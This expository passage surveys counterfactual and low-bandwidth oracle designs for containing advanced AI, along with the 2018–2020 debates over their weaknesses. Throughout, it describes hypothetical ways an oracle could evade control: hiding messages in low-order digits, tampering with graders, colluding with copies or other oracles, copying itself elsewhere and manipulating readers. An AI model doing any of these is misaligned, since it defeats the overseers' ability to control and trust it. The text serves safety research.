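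A few months later, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represented the whole design in a single diagram, using a twin network, which Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl had introduced in 1994 for reasoning about what would have happened if something had been different. The diagram contains two versions of the world. In the actual version people read the answer and react to it, and in the counterfactual version nobody reads it. The reward depends on the answer and on the counterfactual world. No chain of arrows leads from the actual world to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world or to make self-fulfilling predictions.

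The twin diagram shows the oracle's intended goal, while the earlier pair shows how to train it toward that goal. Everitt and colleagues expected the same trick to solve incentive problems in many other settings. They also pointed out that ordinary supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers, usually breaks the chain in the same way. For instance, a network learning to label photographs can't affect what is in them. The counterfactual oracle extends this property to questions about a future that the answer could otherwise change.

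*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) later tightened the definitions by introducing the "instrumental control incentive", which exists only where a system can influence its reward by way of a particular event. By that definition, a counterfactual oracle has no such incentive over the world, because its answer can affect the world only if Alice reads it, and its reward depends on the world only if she doesn't.

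These results depend on drawing the right diagram. *Understanding Agent Incentives* assumes a perfectly rational system that reasons about the effects its decisions cause, and warns that incentives often depend as much on what a system believes as on what is true. An oracle that misunderstood its own situation could therefore behave in ways that an accurate diagram wouldn't predict.

### Erasure inside the model

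With real erasures, a user with an urgent question will sometimes get no answer. Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a design that doesn't need them. The system first learns a model of the real world, including the people who read its answers. It then makes an altered copy, called the planning world, in which those people always see a blank screen. The system works out which answer would best predict events in the planning world and displays that answer on the real screen. It would display 6 for the company that would have made 6, because nobody in the planning world has read a forecast.

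This makes learning harder, because the system has to predict what people do when the screen is blank, but the real screen is never blank, so its records contain no examples. Armstrong's erasures provide such examples, and Holtman interprets them as a form of exploration, in which a system occasionally does something unusual to find out what happens. He suggests that a more sophisticated system could learn instead from occasions when people received an answer to a different question. If that answer revealed nothing about the present question, people learned no more about it than they would have from a blank screen. However, it may be hard to tell which questions are unrelated. An answer about interest rates, for example, could easily change what investors expect of a company with large debts.

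Holtman's design therefore depends on the accuracy of the learned model instead of on real erasures. If the model is wrong about how people behave without an answer, the forecast will be wrong too, and no hidden episode will reveal the mistake. Holtman says only that he intends the answers to be less manipulative than an ordinary oracle's. The problem of the second oracle also remains, because people in the planning world might routinely consult another system when they see a blank screen.

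### What the design takes for granted

Armstrong concluded that his designs could be safe even if the oracle were superintelligent, as long as the tasks were episodic and users were careful when using multiple oracles. His argument also depends on a secure grader, a truly myopic oracle and genuine randomness, and critics soon questioned whether anyone could guarantee these conditions.

Erasure hides the answer from people, but the grader still receives it. If some string of characters could make the grading software malfunction and record a perfect score, the oracle would have an incentive to output that string. The safest grader would do little more than measure the distance between two numbers, and the correct value would have to come from a source the oracle couldn't influence. A causal diagram can't establish that a grader is secure, because it contains only the arrows that somebody thought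 to draw. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* gives the example of a Super Mario game in which the right sequence of moves makes the game run arbitrary code. In principle, a system playing it could use this to give itself a high score without finishing.

Without myopia, an oracle could reveal the key a little at a time over many episodes. Armstrong accepts that this would leave no safety, but he offers a remedy for an oracle that cares very slightly about the future. Alice can allow fewer digits in the answer. Under squared error, moving an answer by 0.0001 from its best value adds only 0.00000001 to the penalty, so an oracle could hide a message in the last few digits with almost no loss of reward. If Alice accepts only whole numbers and the best answer is 6, the smallest possible lie adds 1 to the penalty. The remedy works less well if the expected value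 is 6.5, because 6 and 7 are then equally good and the oracle can choose either.

The oracle must also be unable to predict when erasure will happen. The LessWrong post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* puts this in machine learning terms: the oracle keeps learning while people use it, but trains only on randomly selected rounds. The post quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described essentially the same procedure under the name "counterfactual oversight". He argued that if the system can't predict the selection, it can't tell the graded rounds from the others, so good behaviour in the graded rounds has to carry over to the rest. But computers usually produce "random" numbers from a formula and a starting value, and a very capable oracle might work out both. It could then predict which answers Alice would read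 and put anything in them without losing reward.

The oracle must also be unable to influence the chance of erasure. Under squared error, its reward is zero at best and usually negative when the answer is erased, but always zero when Alice reads it, so it would gain by preventing erasure. Erasure also has to be unrelated to the subject of the question. If answers were erased mainly during power cuts, the oracle would answer a question about next year's profits by predicting profits in a year with power cuts.

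## The low-bandwidth oracle

A counterfactual oracle can give an answer of any length because its reward never depends on a reader. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, people read every answer and the oracle would still gain from being released, but it can only choose from a list *L* of permitted answers. An answer goes on the list only if there is good reason to think it wouldn't lead to escape. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no".

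People can draw up the list by reading and judging each candidate. If they want the oracle to give more general answers, they can instead estimate *K*, the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and allow any message shorter than that. This saves a lot of reading, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible answers, and 20 bits allow over a million. But Armstrong and O'Rourke give no method for estimating *K*, and it probably depends on the question. For example, "yes" is harmless when someone asks whether it will rain on Sunday, but not when a general asks whether to launch his missiles first.

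### Picking one of five shares

Suppose the list contains five companies, and the user wants to know whose share price will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies on the list and r(o) is the named company's rank at the end of the week, with 1 for the best. Naming the eventual winner earns (5 − 1)/4 = 1. Second place earns 0.75, third 0.5, fourth 0.25 and last place 0.

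This doesn't always reward the oracle most for naming the most likely winner. Suppose company A has a 40% chance of coming first and a 60% chance of coming last, B is certain to come second, and the other three each have a 20% chance of winning. Naming A earns 0.4 on average and naming B earns 0.75, so the oracle names B, which has no chance of winning. A user who wants the most likely winner should give a reward of 1 for first place and 0 for everything else, because the list and the reward together define the question the oracle answers.

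The answer can also move the market, since the user and anyone else who hears it may buy the shares. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose answers don't depend on being known, such as which of five cities will have the most rain. They also recommend a wider class of questions, which they call "top answer preserving". To define it, they add a blank answer, ∅, to the list, meaning that the oracle stays silent. A question is top answer preserving if

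argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′))

Here argmax means "the answer *o′* on the list that makes the following quantity largest", and *o* is what the oracle actually outputs. The left side is the answer that would have scored best if the oracle had stayed silent, and the right side is the answer that scores best when people read it. If the two answers match, the oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle.

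Suppose being named adds two percentage points to a company's return for the week. Without an answer, A would gain 6%, B would gain 3% and the others would gain less. If the oracle names A, A gains 8% and comes first. If the oracle names B, B gains 5% and still finishes behind A's 6%. The best answer is A either way, so the question passes, even though the answer affects the price.

Now suppose that if the oracle stayed silent, A would gain 3%, B 2%, C 1.5% and the others less than 1%. If the oracle names B, B gains 4% and overtakes A, and C would also overtake A if the oracle named it. The question fails because the oracle would earn the full reward for naming any of the three, so it has no reason to prefer A.

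With some questions, the reward favours a self-fulfilling answer. Suppose a user asks which of five banks will fail this month. If the oracle stays silent, a large, shaky bank has a 3% chance of failing and a small lender has a 1% chance. Naming the small lender would start a run that almost certainly destroys it, whereas the government would rescue the large bank. The oracle therefore gets the most reward by naming the small lender. Someone checking the list for answers that might lead to escape would have no reason to remove a bank's name. *Contest* acknowledges that a low-bandwidth oracle's answer is a "self-confirming prediction" and relies on the short list to limit the damage, which in this case limits the oracle to five possible bank runs.

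### Goals that nobody can write down

People always read the low-bandwidth oracle's answer, so they can also grade it. This is an advantage over the counterfactual oracle, which needs an automatic grader for the erased rounds. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest using the low-bandwidth oracle for goals like "We'll know it when we see it". A capable enough oracle could work out what its users want and how they will judge the result, even if they can't put it into words.

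Their example is a funder with a list of research projects in fields such as biotechnology and economics. If the funder supports only the project that the oracle recommends, it may be hard to say afterwards whether the recommendation was good. So the funder also supports a second project, chosen at random from the list. The oracle's reward depends on how much better its project did than the random one, and the funder's assessment can be entirely subjective.

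*Contest* describes a version in which the oracle earns its reward if the funder judges its project better than the random one, by any margin. This could change the recommendation. Suppose one project is sure to be worth 6, a riskier one has a 20% chance of being worth 50 and is otherwise worthless, and all the others are worth 5. Compared with one of these others, the safe project is always better, but only by 1. The risky one is better only 20% of the time, but by 5 on average across all outcomes. The oracle would therefore recommend the safe project under the *Contest* version and the risky one under the original.

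Either version rewards the oracle for predicting the funder's opinion, which isn't quite the same as predicting good research. The oracle might earn more reward by picking a team that writes excellent progress reports than one that makes a discovery the funder doesn't understand. The funder could also favour the recommended project simply because a very capable AI picked it. Using judges who don't know which project the oracle recommended would avoid this second problem, but not the first.

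*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) split the prize for the best low-bandwidth question between Wei Dai, who proposed using the oracle to predict crime, and William_S, who proposed using it to criticise plans, such as a plan for building a safe AI. In William_S's design, people would list possible lines of criticism and the oracle would pick one. They would then spend equal time on that line and on a random one, and judge which had been more useful. The oracle writes nothing itself, so it has little chance to slip in a persuasive argument, but it could still save researchers a lot of time.

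A commenter on *Contest* raised a problem with asking the oracle to choose between courses of action. If a hostile AI is about to appear elsewhere and one of the listed actions would stop it, the oracle might recommend a different action so that the hostile AI takes over and gives it the maximum reward. This could happen even if each action looks sensible on its own. Shorter episodes would help, since the hostile AI would have less time to take over before the oracle receives its reward, but a funder may need a year to judge a research project.

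### Many short answers

A list of safe answers protects the user only if the oracle's reward ends with each episode. Otherwise, the oracle could spell out a harmful message through its answers to many questions. With episodic reward, each poor answer it gave to spell out the message would lower its reward for that episode, and it would gain nothing from being released later.

When answers tie for the best score, an oracle can choose among them without lowering its score, as it can when forecasts are rounded to whole numbers. In the share example that failed the test, an oracle that cared even slightly about the future could use its choice among A, B and C to send part of a message.

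Using several oracles raises a similar problem. Suppose the user thinks that no message of 5 bits or less is dangerous, but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. The user might ask Oracle 1 for the first 5 bits and Oracle 2 for the last 5. Each oracle has 32 vetted answers, but together they can produce 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations that nobody has vetted. One of these might persuade the user to release both oracles, even though each half is harmless on its own.

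If the user can grade the answer only after receiving both halves, the oracles may do better by colluding. Suppose each earns 1 for a correct answer, 10 for release and 0 otherwise. If Oracle 1 assigns probability *p* to Oracle 2 giving its half of the dangerous message, then giving its own half earns 10*p* on average, while answering honestly earns 1 − *p*. Colluding is better when *p* is more than 1/11, or about 9%. The oracles can do this without communicating, but each has to expect the other to aim for the same message, which is easier to imagine if they are copies of the same system.

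Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to check and reward the first answer, shut down Oracle 1, and only then run Oracle 2. Whether this is possible depends on the question. If a machine has 1,024 parts in 32 modules and one part is faulty, an engineer can ask the first oracle which module contains the fault, replace that module to see whether the machine works, and then ask a second oracle which of the module's 32 parts is faulty. But if the answer is a ten-digit binary code for a lock that opens only when every digit is right, the engineer can't check the first five digits separately.

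Step-by-step checking removes Oracle 1's reason to collude, but Oracle 2 could still exploit a dangerous message that happens to begin with the correct first half. Once the first half is known, only 32 combinations remain, so the user can prevent this by vetting them all before running Oracle 2.

### Can "yes" and "no" be dangerous?

One argument is that even a yes-or-no oracle is dangerous if people ask it enough questions. Any computer program is a string of 0s and 1s, so a user could get a whole program from the oracle by asking whether the first bit is 1, then the second, and so on. A program of a thousand bytes would take 8,000 questions. The oracle might answer honestly for years to gain people's trust, and then dictate a program that served its own purposes.

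People who wanted a long answer from a restricted oracle might ask such questions, and Paul Christiano proposed something similar in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010). He imagined a supply of hostile "genies", each trapped behind a filter. A genie gives the filter a mathematical proof, and after a fixed delay the filter tells the user only whether the proof is valid. The user destroys any genie that fails, which is the outcome it most wants to avoid. The user asks one genie for a proof of length 1, the next for a proof of length 2, and so on until one succeeds. The user then asks for a proof of that length beginning with 0, or with 1 if that fails, and recovers the remaining bits in the same way, using a new genie for each question. This takes about two questions per bit. If every genie does its best, the user ends up with the shortest proof the genies can find, or the first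 in alphabetical order if there are several, so no genie has chosen the proof's content.

Christiano later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all" and referred readers to two commenters. Much of the discussion was about whether the genies could coordinate. The filter can confirm that a genie succeeded, but it can't show whether a genie that failed could have succeeded. Some genies might therefore hold back a harmless proof and accept destruction, so that the search would lead to a longer proof containing a hidden harmful message. Christiano had replied that a genie that cared most about its own fate would gain nothing by this.

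A similar reply to the yes-or-no argument relies on episodic reward. If the user can grade each bit before asking for the next, a myopic oracle has no reason to sacrifice the current reward for a later plan. But users usually can't grade a program one bit at a time, because it has to be complete before they can run it. All 8,000 answers would then share one reward, which makes them a single 8,000-bit answer. A low-bandwidth oracle isn't allowed to give an answer that long, so the argument is a good reason to count the bits in a whole episode instead of in each reply.

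This reply works only if the oracle is myopic, meaning that it cares about only one episode. In a comment on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post announcing the two designs, a reader asked whether he was just assuming that the AI would "play nice". Armstrong replied that people give the oracle its goal, so in theory they can build it to be myopic, and train it that way if it needs training. The exchange was about the counterfactual oracle, but the low-bandwidth oracle relies on the same assumption.

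### Are the answers too short to matter?

Another objection is that a system this restricted may be safe but can't do anything important. Yudkowsky argued this about weak systems in general in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He noted that "a sponge is very passively safe" too, but building a weak system doesn't stop another developer from building a dangerous one six months later. He thought an AI would have to help with a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He also thought that no AI that was safe only because it was weak could do this.

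Yudkowsky argued that if people can foresee all the effects of an AI's plan, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field. He wasn't writing specifically about low-bandwidth oracles, but the point applies to them. If people vet every answer on the list in advance, the oracle can tell them which is best but can't suggest a new one.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* replies that a boxed AI could still help with a pivotal act by solving problems that people have stated mathematically. The AI would use interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted system answers a series of challenges until a much simpler checker accepts its claim. People wouldn't have to trust the AI, but they would still have to state the right problem. AI safety researchers often don't know which theorem they need, and learning whether the wrong one is true won't help much.

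*In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* makes a more modest reply: people could ask a weak oracle how to build a stronger one and make the changes themselves. It also argues that someone will always be able to build something more powerful and less safe, so developers will have to coordinate at some point and might as well do it when they have oracles. This is a fair answer to Yudkowsky's demand for a pivotal act, since an oracle doesn't have to save the world by itself if laws or agreements also restrain developers. The reply works less well for a low-bandwidth oracle, because advice on building a better AI is hard to fit into five bits. *underspecification of oracle ai* suggests that some oracles may be powerful enough for a pivotal act yet easier to make safe than agents, but it is about systems that generate long outputs.

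Short answers can still be powerful, though. A typical chess position has 30 or 40 legal moves, so naming one takes about five bits, and every legal move is harmless in itself. Yet a player who asked a modern chess program for each move would beat the world champion. Most of that strength comes from combining many answers toward one goal, which the safety rules are meant to prevent. If the oracle's reward were the result of the game, the player would have to wait for the result before asking again, so they could ask about only one move per game.

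## Objections raised between 2018 and 2020

The case for both oracles rests on what each would gain from a given answer. It leaves open whether anyone could build a grader and a training process that fit the argument, and how the oracles would behave in a world with other capable machines. Between 2018 and 2020, readers of LessWrong and its companion site, the AI Alignment Forum, discussed these gaps, mostly in comment threads. Some of the problems they found would affect any trained system, so they are not reasons to prefer a different design. Others arise because the counterfactual oracle predicts a world in which nobody reads its answer.

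### Can a grader withstand a superintelligence?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thought the design depended on out-engineering a superintelligence. The oracle searches for the output that gets the best grade from a physical grading machine in the same world. If the search is powerful enough, a single flaw in the machine or the box might let the oracle get a better grade than it would by answering the question. Turner thought making the grading machine hard to hack ran into the same problems as making the box hard to open.

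Wei Dai asked whether any work on AI safety escaped this complaint. Turner gave the example of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI starts out unsure what a person wants and learns it by working with them. He didn't expect it to work in general, but thought it was at least an attempt to give the AI a reason to help. He felt Armstrong had noticed that an AI would benefit from manipulation and then ruled manipulation out, without analysing where it comes from.

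Dai argued that manipulation can improve an oracle's grade when the grade depends on something that happens after the output is released. If the answer is hidden and the grader only compares two numbers, there is very little to attack. Turner replied that this only moved the difficulty to the grader. The best-scoring output for a share-price forecaster might be the right price, or it might be one that alters the grading machine so that it always reports a match. Nobody would notice, because people have agreed not to look at hidden answers. Switching the oracle off between episodes doesn't solve the problem either, since the oracle needs time to think before it answers and might use that time to copy itself elsewhere. Someone could read a hidden answer after it is graded, when a myopic oracle has nothing left to gain. This might expose a crude attack, but only after the attack had worked.

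The comments on Dai's post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* took this further. Suppose training produces a model with a goal of its own. That goal might be to give answers close to the true value, or it might be to make the grader record a small error. Models with either goal forecast 6 for the company that would have made 6, and they behave differently only once one of them finds a way to tamper with the grader, so Alice can't distinguish them by their ordinary grades. Even a model with the first goal isn't safe, because it could escape and change the company's accounts to match its answer. Alice needs a third kind of model that tries to be accurate but behaves as if it had no influence over the true value, even when it does. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and wondered whether training could be made to find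 it. His post had claimed that with a secure grader, self-confirming predictions and attacks on the reward "can't happen", and he added a note that he had changed his mind.

Any system with an automatic grader could learn to exploit flaws in that grader. A counterfactual oracle that forecasts a single number is less exposed than most, because its grader only has to subtract the forecast from the actual value, which is hard to exploit. It loses that advantage on many of the questions people most wanted to ask. For example, a grader that compares a predicted research paper with the real one would itself be a machine learning model with unknown flaws.

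### Caring about the next episode

Michaël Trazzi questioned the assumption that the oracle cares only about the current episode. An intelligent oracle would understand that after it shuts down, a nearly identical one will probably face a similar question. If it wants that successor to do well, it has a reason to escape now.

He also worried that an oracle early in its training, when it tries outputs more or less at random, might hit on an escape message by accident. But a random string of 100 letters and spaces has about a 1 in 10¹⁴³ chance of matching any particular message. Even if a trillion trillion different messages would work, the risk would be negligible unless something pushed the oracle towards them.

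One reply to the main worry was that the makers could build the oracle to be myopic. But an oracle that values only its own reward might still help its copies, depending on its decision theory. In causal decision theory, an action's value depends only on what it causes. An oracle using it has no reason to help later copies, because doing so can't change what earlier copies did. Functional decision theory treats a decision as the output of a calculation that every copy runs. An oracle that reasons this way might help its successors escape because it concludes that its predecessors, running the same calculation, would have done the same for it. Myopia therefore seems to require causal decision theory or something close to it, and training would have to produce that as well.

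A separate dispute was whether training produces myopia at all. A participant called Ofer described a training method that looks only at the current episode and still favours long-term planning. The method replaces all of a model's settings with random ones if it fails an episode, and leaves them unchanged if it succeeds. A model that succeeds 99% of the time has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a thousand episodes, while a model that always succeeds because it arranges for the next question to be easy is certain to survive.

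Gradient descent, the method behind most modern AI, calculates how a small change to each internal setting would have affected the grade, then adjusts every setting in the direction that would have improved it. If a setting makes today's answer worse to improve tomorrow's, gradient descent adjusts that setting to improve today's answer. Ofer agreed that his argument didn't apply to gradient descent, though he thought it might still apply to evolutionary methods, which copy the successful models and discard the rest. Another participant said that most algorithms in use were known to converge, at least roughly, on the best reward within each episode.

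Evan Hubinger, who had recently co-written the paper that named the inner alignment problem, was less reassured. He described two ways training could produce a model that pursues goals beyond its current episode. Some training methods reward long-term planning. Population-based training, for example, runs many models side by side and can favour those that do well over many episodes. But even a method that never rewards long-term planning might produce a model with long-term goals, if such models are simpler or easier to find.

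Dai doubted that this would happen under gradient descent. Some of the model's settings would presumably control how far ahead it looks, and training would keep turning them down. Hubinger answered that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, usually does teach it to value later rewards within an episode. A reward one step later might count for 0.99 of a reward now. The engineers intend rewards after the episode ends to count for nothing, but the model might keep multiplying by 0.99. Dai pointed out that a counterfactual oracle answers in a single step, so its makers needn't teach it to value later rewards, which is a real advantage over training an agent. But he added that goals can go wrong in so many other ways that researchers should probably work on the general problem.

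In the thread under *Contest*, Hubinger showed that a reward formula gives little control over what a model comes to care about. He wanted to stop copies of an oracle from cooperating across related questions, so he subtracted the average penalty on the other questions from the penalty on each one. The copies could then no longer all gain at once. But the subtracted amount doesn't depend on the answer to the question at hand, so gradient descent would make the same adjustments as before. After this training, a model that cares about one answer and a model that cares about the total could look nearly identical. He thought anyone who expected to train a counterfactual oracle was already in trouble, because most of the goals a model might acquire would extend beyond the hidden episodes.

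In the same thread, Christiano objected to an inference everyone was making, that a model will avoid manipulation just because manipulation earns no reward. This assumes that the model is trying to get reward. He wanted arguments that some model the training method could produce has the desired property, and that the method will find it. The objection also applies to DeepMind's causal diagrams, which show what a reward-seeking system would gain but not whether training produces such a system.

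Myopia may not be enough. Ofer imagined an oracle that cares only about its current answer but can't tell which copy of itself it is. If it caused somebody to run a million copies on very reliable hardware, with the right answer stored where each copy would find it, it would probably be one of those copies and so have the right answer. Training would penalise any such behaviour that appeared in a graded episode, so this too became a question about how a model behaves in situations it hasn't met. These problems affect any system meant to stay within an episode, and erasure doesn't affect them.

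### The parable of Predict-O-Matic

In October 2019, Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), used a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, to explore which training methods reward manipulation. In the story, a start-up is building a machine that will predict everything for everyone. An intern points out that its answers will shape events and that several different answers may each come true if announced, so the machine needs a way to choose between them. The founder doesn't want to build anybody's values into the product, so he decides that it will give whichever answer has the smallest expected error.

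This worries the intern more, because an unpredictable company makes the machine's forecasts less accurate, and a forecast that sinks the company's share price would remove that problem. A machine that really chose answers this way would favor answers that made the world easy to predict, even if they also made it dull or grim.

An engineer replies that the machine treats its answer as the observation it expects, not as a cause of events, so it doesn't choose between futures. Its training moves each answer towards what happened. In Armstrong's toy economy, where publishing a forecast of 6 raises the profit to 7.8, such a machine would forecast 7.8 next time and keep adjusting towards the self-consistent 10.5, without ever searching for an outcome that is easy to predict. For the manufacturer with the loan, a machine that started at 30% would stay there, because its readers would then make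 30% true, even though 90% would earn a better score.

Other training methods do favor the forecast with the lower expected error. Suppose the company tests thousands of randomly generated machines in the world and keeps the one with the smallest error. A machine that announces 90% has an expected squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.21 for one that announces 30%, so it tends to win. Reinforcement learning gives the same result more gradually. If a machine announces each figure half the time, its average error is 0.15, and because the 90% forecasts do better than that, training makes them more common. *Contest* includes a similar observation by Christiano, who thought that trial-and-error learning inside an oracle might bring it closer to the kind of system Armstrong had in mind.

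Demski's engineer therefore has a good reply to the intern, but only for one family of methods. Even with those methods, training settles on a self-consistent answer that may depend on where it started. Christiano saw nothing wrong with that, because he wanted to avoid powerful optimisation working against people, and a process that drifts to the nearest stable answer isn't doing that. But a forecast of 90% does the manufacturer the same damage whether or not anything favoured it. If the forecast is erased before anyone sees it, random testing, reinforcement learning and gradient descent should all lead to 30%.

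The story then compares the inside of the machine to a prediction market, where traders profit by correcting the current price. A well-known flaw of such markets is that a trader can bet on an event and then cause it. Parts of a large trained system might be in a similar position if each gains influence by improving the overall forecast. If the forecast probability of a bankruptcy were 0.3, a part that could cause the bankruptcy would raise the forecast to 1 and be credited with reducing the squared error from 0.49 to 0. If the forecast were already 0.99, the reduction could be only 0.0001. These parts would therefore gain most from events that the current forecast treats as unlikely, whereas a machine graded only on its total error would do better in a predictable world.

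Nobody had shown that trained networks contain anything like these traders. When a commenter argued that the machine wouldn't make self-fulfilling prophecies by default, Demski noted that the commenter's list of things that could go wrong omitted inner alignment.

### More than one oracle

Erasure protects a forecast only if no other forecasts are available in the episodes where the answer is hidden. Armstrong's rules stop Alice from consulting a second oracle after an erasure, but they don't apply to anyone else. Suppose two investment firms each run a counterfactual oracle, and each erases 1% of its answers using its own random draw. When the first firm's answer is erased, the second firm still publishes its own 99% of the time.

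In the toy economy, the first oracle would then learn to predict

0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6*o*)

for the company that would have made 6, where *o* is the second firm's forecast. If both oracles give the same answer, it comes to about 10.39, which is almost the self-consistent 10.5. Neither system has to be clever or intend anything. They learn from each other's published answers, and the protection nearly vanishes.

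The firms could fix this by sharing one random draw, so that both answers are withheld together and both oracles go back to forecasting 6. That would require cooperation between competitors, and eventually between countries. Unlike the doubts about graders and myopia, this objection applies specifically to the counterfactual oracle, because an ordinary oracle isn't designed to forecast what would happen if no one read its answer.

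A related problem affects an oracle that predicts a world in which it doesn't exist. Being asked an important question is evidence that people want an oracle to answer it, so the oracle might predict that they would build another one. That replacement would reason the same way about its own replacement, until the chain settled on a self-consistent answer. One proposed remedy was to have the oracle predict a world in which nobody can ever read any oracle's answer. That world is stranger, and forecasts about it would be less useful to people who live in one full of oracles.

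In 2019 Armstrong himself described a more deliberate failure. Two counterfactual oracles could each hide in the last few digits of their answers the design for an AI that would give the other oracle the highest possible reward. Changing those digits would barely reduce an oracle's own reward. An oracle that follows causal decision theory would still have no reason to do it, because its message benefits only the other oracle. An oracle that treats its decision as shared with every similar reasoner would expect the other to do the same for it. Low-bandwidth oracles could also do this by contributing a few bits each, if there were enough of them. Armstrong added that this wouldn't happen automatically and would depend on how the oracles make decisions, what they gain, and what precautions people take.

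Building only one oracle doesn't fully solve this, because the oracle also has to be sure it is the only one. An oracle that knows little about the world might suspect that others exist, so the danger could appear early in development.

Another commenter argued that causal decision theory might not help. One oracle could predict share prices and another crop yields, each by simulating a world without itself, and both could publish numbers that encode the same hostile AI. In the world that the crop oracle simulates, the share-price numbers have already released the AI, which controls the harvest so that the yields encode its program. The crop oracle's forecast therefore correctly describes what would happen if that oracle stayed silent, and the share-price oracle's forecast is correct for the same reason.

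This is a self-consistent pair of answers, like the forecast of 10.5, but far more elaborate. The argument shows that such a pair could exist, but gives little reason to think two oracles would arrive at it, because so many harmless pairs are also self-consistent.

To fix this, the same commenter suggested that each oracle search its simulation for any process that performs the same calculation as itself and replace the result with a blank. He compared this to running a simulated universe and intervening whenever anything in it computed the millionth digit of pi, so that the answer always came out as 7. Each oracle would then behave as if it were alone. But the fix would need a definition of when two programs perform "the same calculation", and a critic pointed out that one oracle doesn't necessarily know when the other stays silent.

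### Answers written by a hostile AI

An entry in Armstrong's contest, submitted under the name cousin_it, raised a problem that doesn't require the oracle to misbehave. It proposed a very general question. The user commits to watching events for a week if the oracle's answer stays hidden, and then writing the most useful message they can to their past self. The oracle predicts that message, which might contain lottery numbers, scientific results or the location of a disaster.

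The message could reach back further if it included a prediction from the following week's oracle, which included one from the week after that. In *Contest*, cousin_it called this a "bucket brigade" and immediately warned against it. If a hostile AI takes over at any point along the chain, it can write the message, and an accurate oracle would deliver that message to people in the present. They might follow the instructions in it and cause the takeover to happen sooner.

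Suppose a hostile AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking over in any given week. A single one-week prediction carries that risk, but a chain of weekly predictions covering ten years has about a 5% chance of including a takeover. Such a chain can form unintentionally. If oracles are in common use and their prediction periods overlap, the events that one predicts will include the published answers of the next.

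The objection applies to any oracle that gives long answers, but it is stronger against counterfactual oracles, because their answers come from a world without the oracle's answer. If people come to rely on oracles for their safety, that world is more dangerous than the real one.

A hostile AI would need an unusual motive to exploit a counterfactual oracle. Such an AI exists in the world where nobody read the oracle's answer, but its message takes effect only in the world where somebody did. It would have to sacrifice something in its own world to benefit a counterpart in a world that never happened. This resembles a puzzle philosophers call counterfactual mugging, in which a stranger asks you for $100 after a coin lands tails. He explains that if it had landed heads, he would have given you $10,000, but only if he had predicted that you would pay on tails. Whether a hostile AI would make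 a similar sacrifice depends on its decision theory.

The participants found a good remedy for the chain, which is to use no oracles for *N* days after an erasure involving a prediction *N* days ahead. The hidden world then contains no later predictions to pass on. Since erasures are rare, the operators could charge users a little extra and compensate them when a service shuts down, an arrangement that cousin_it called "erasure insurance". He thought this was a big improvement. A hostile AI could still appear within the *N* days, so shorter predictions are safer.

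Another entrant tried to limit the damage statistically. The oracle would produce a hundred possible messages, of which perhaps ten came from hostile AIs, and people would see only an answer calculated from all of them. The operators could add enough noise that changing any one message altered the probability of each possible answer by no more than about 1%, so ten hostile messages could raise it by at most about 10%. Dai objected that this much noise would destroy most of what people wanted from an oracle. A count of how many messages sound panicked would still be useful with noise added, but a research paper would become unreadable.

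### Odd beliefs and bad imitations

Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* lists problems that erasure leaves unsolved. He said they weren't specific to counterfactual oracles, but he objected that *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* had called its two designs "both safe and useful" while these problems remained.

One objection is close to cousin_it's worry. The oracle might predict that a hostile AI or an unfriendly government will take control of its training data or its reward, and shape its answer to suit whoever takes over, even if the question has nothing to do with the takeover.

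A stranger objection is that the oracle might suspect it is in a simulation. Its past data would fit the theory that the world is what it seems, but would fit equally well the theory that the world is a simulation whose operators will change the correct answer at a certain moment, because the two theories disagree only about that moment. Suppose the oracle gives the simulation theory a 1% weight and expects the simulators to replace the company's profit of 6 with 1,000. Under squared error, its best forecast is 0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 15.94. Even if the world is not a simulation, people would then act on a forecast determined largely by what the oracle expects simulators to do.

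The reasoning is sound if the weight is as high as 1%, but that figure is an assumption, and nobody in the debate could say what a trained network would believe about such things.

Dai's more practical objection is that a system that can't predict a person exactly has to approximate, and the approximation might behave like somebody with different values. An oracle asked what a careful researcher would write could reproduce her vocabulary and technical skill but not the scruples that stop her from publishing something dangerous. The difference might barely affect an average measure of similarity. Although the objection appeared on a general list, it matters particularly for counterfactual oracles because their supposedly safe uses often involved predicting human work.

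The last item was inner alignment, the concern that training might not produce a model that cares only about the current episode, and only in the case where nobody reads its answer. This problem had already come up in the arguments about graders and myopia. Dai had asked Armstrong whether the designs assumed something like an improved version of existing machine learning, and felt that he hadn't received a useful answer. When another contest participant asked whether to treat such training problems as solved, Armstrong replied that people could assume either, depending on their suggestion. Some of the talking past each other arose because Armstrong was asking what a system with a given goal would do, while his critics wanted to know how anyone would give it that goal.

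### A thousand dollars for good questions

Armstrong announced the contest on 31 July 2019 and gave people a month to submit as many entries as they liked. He offered $350 for the best question to put to a counterfactual oracle, $350 for the best one for a low-bandwidth oracle, and $300 to divide among interesting ideas that didn't quite work. After the first entries came in, he also required entries to state how long each episode would last and how to calculate the result by the end of it. When Armstrong (2019) reminded readers of the deadline in *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs*, Dai suggested that future contests also pay for comments that expose flaws.

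*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, published in June 2020, reports that Armstrong awarded cousin_it $150 for finding the flaw in chains of predictions and Christiano $50 for criticising another entry. These two awards made up two-thirds of the smaller fund.

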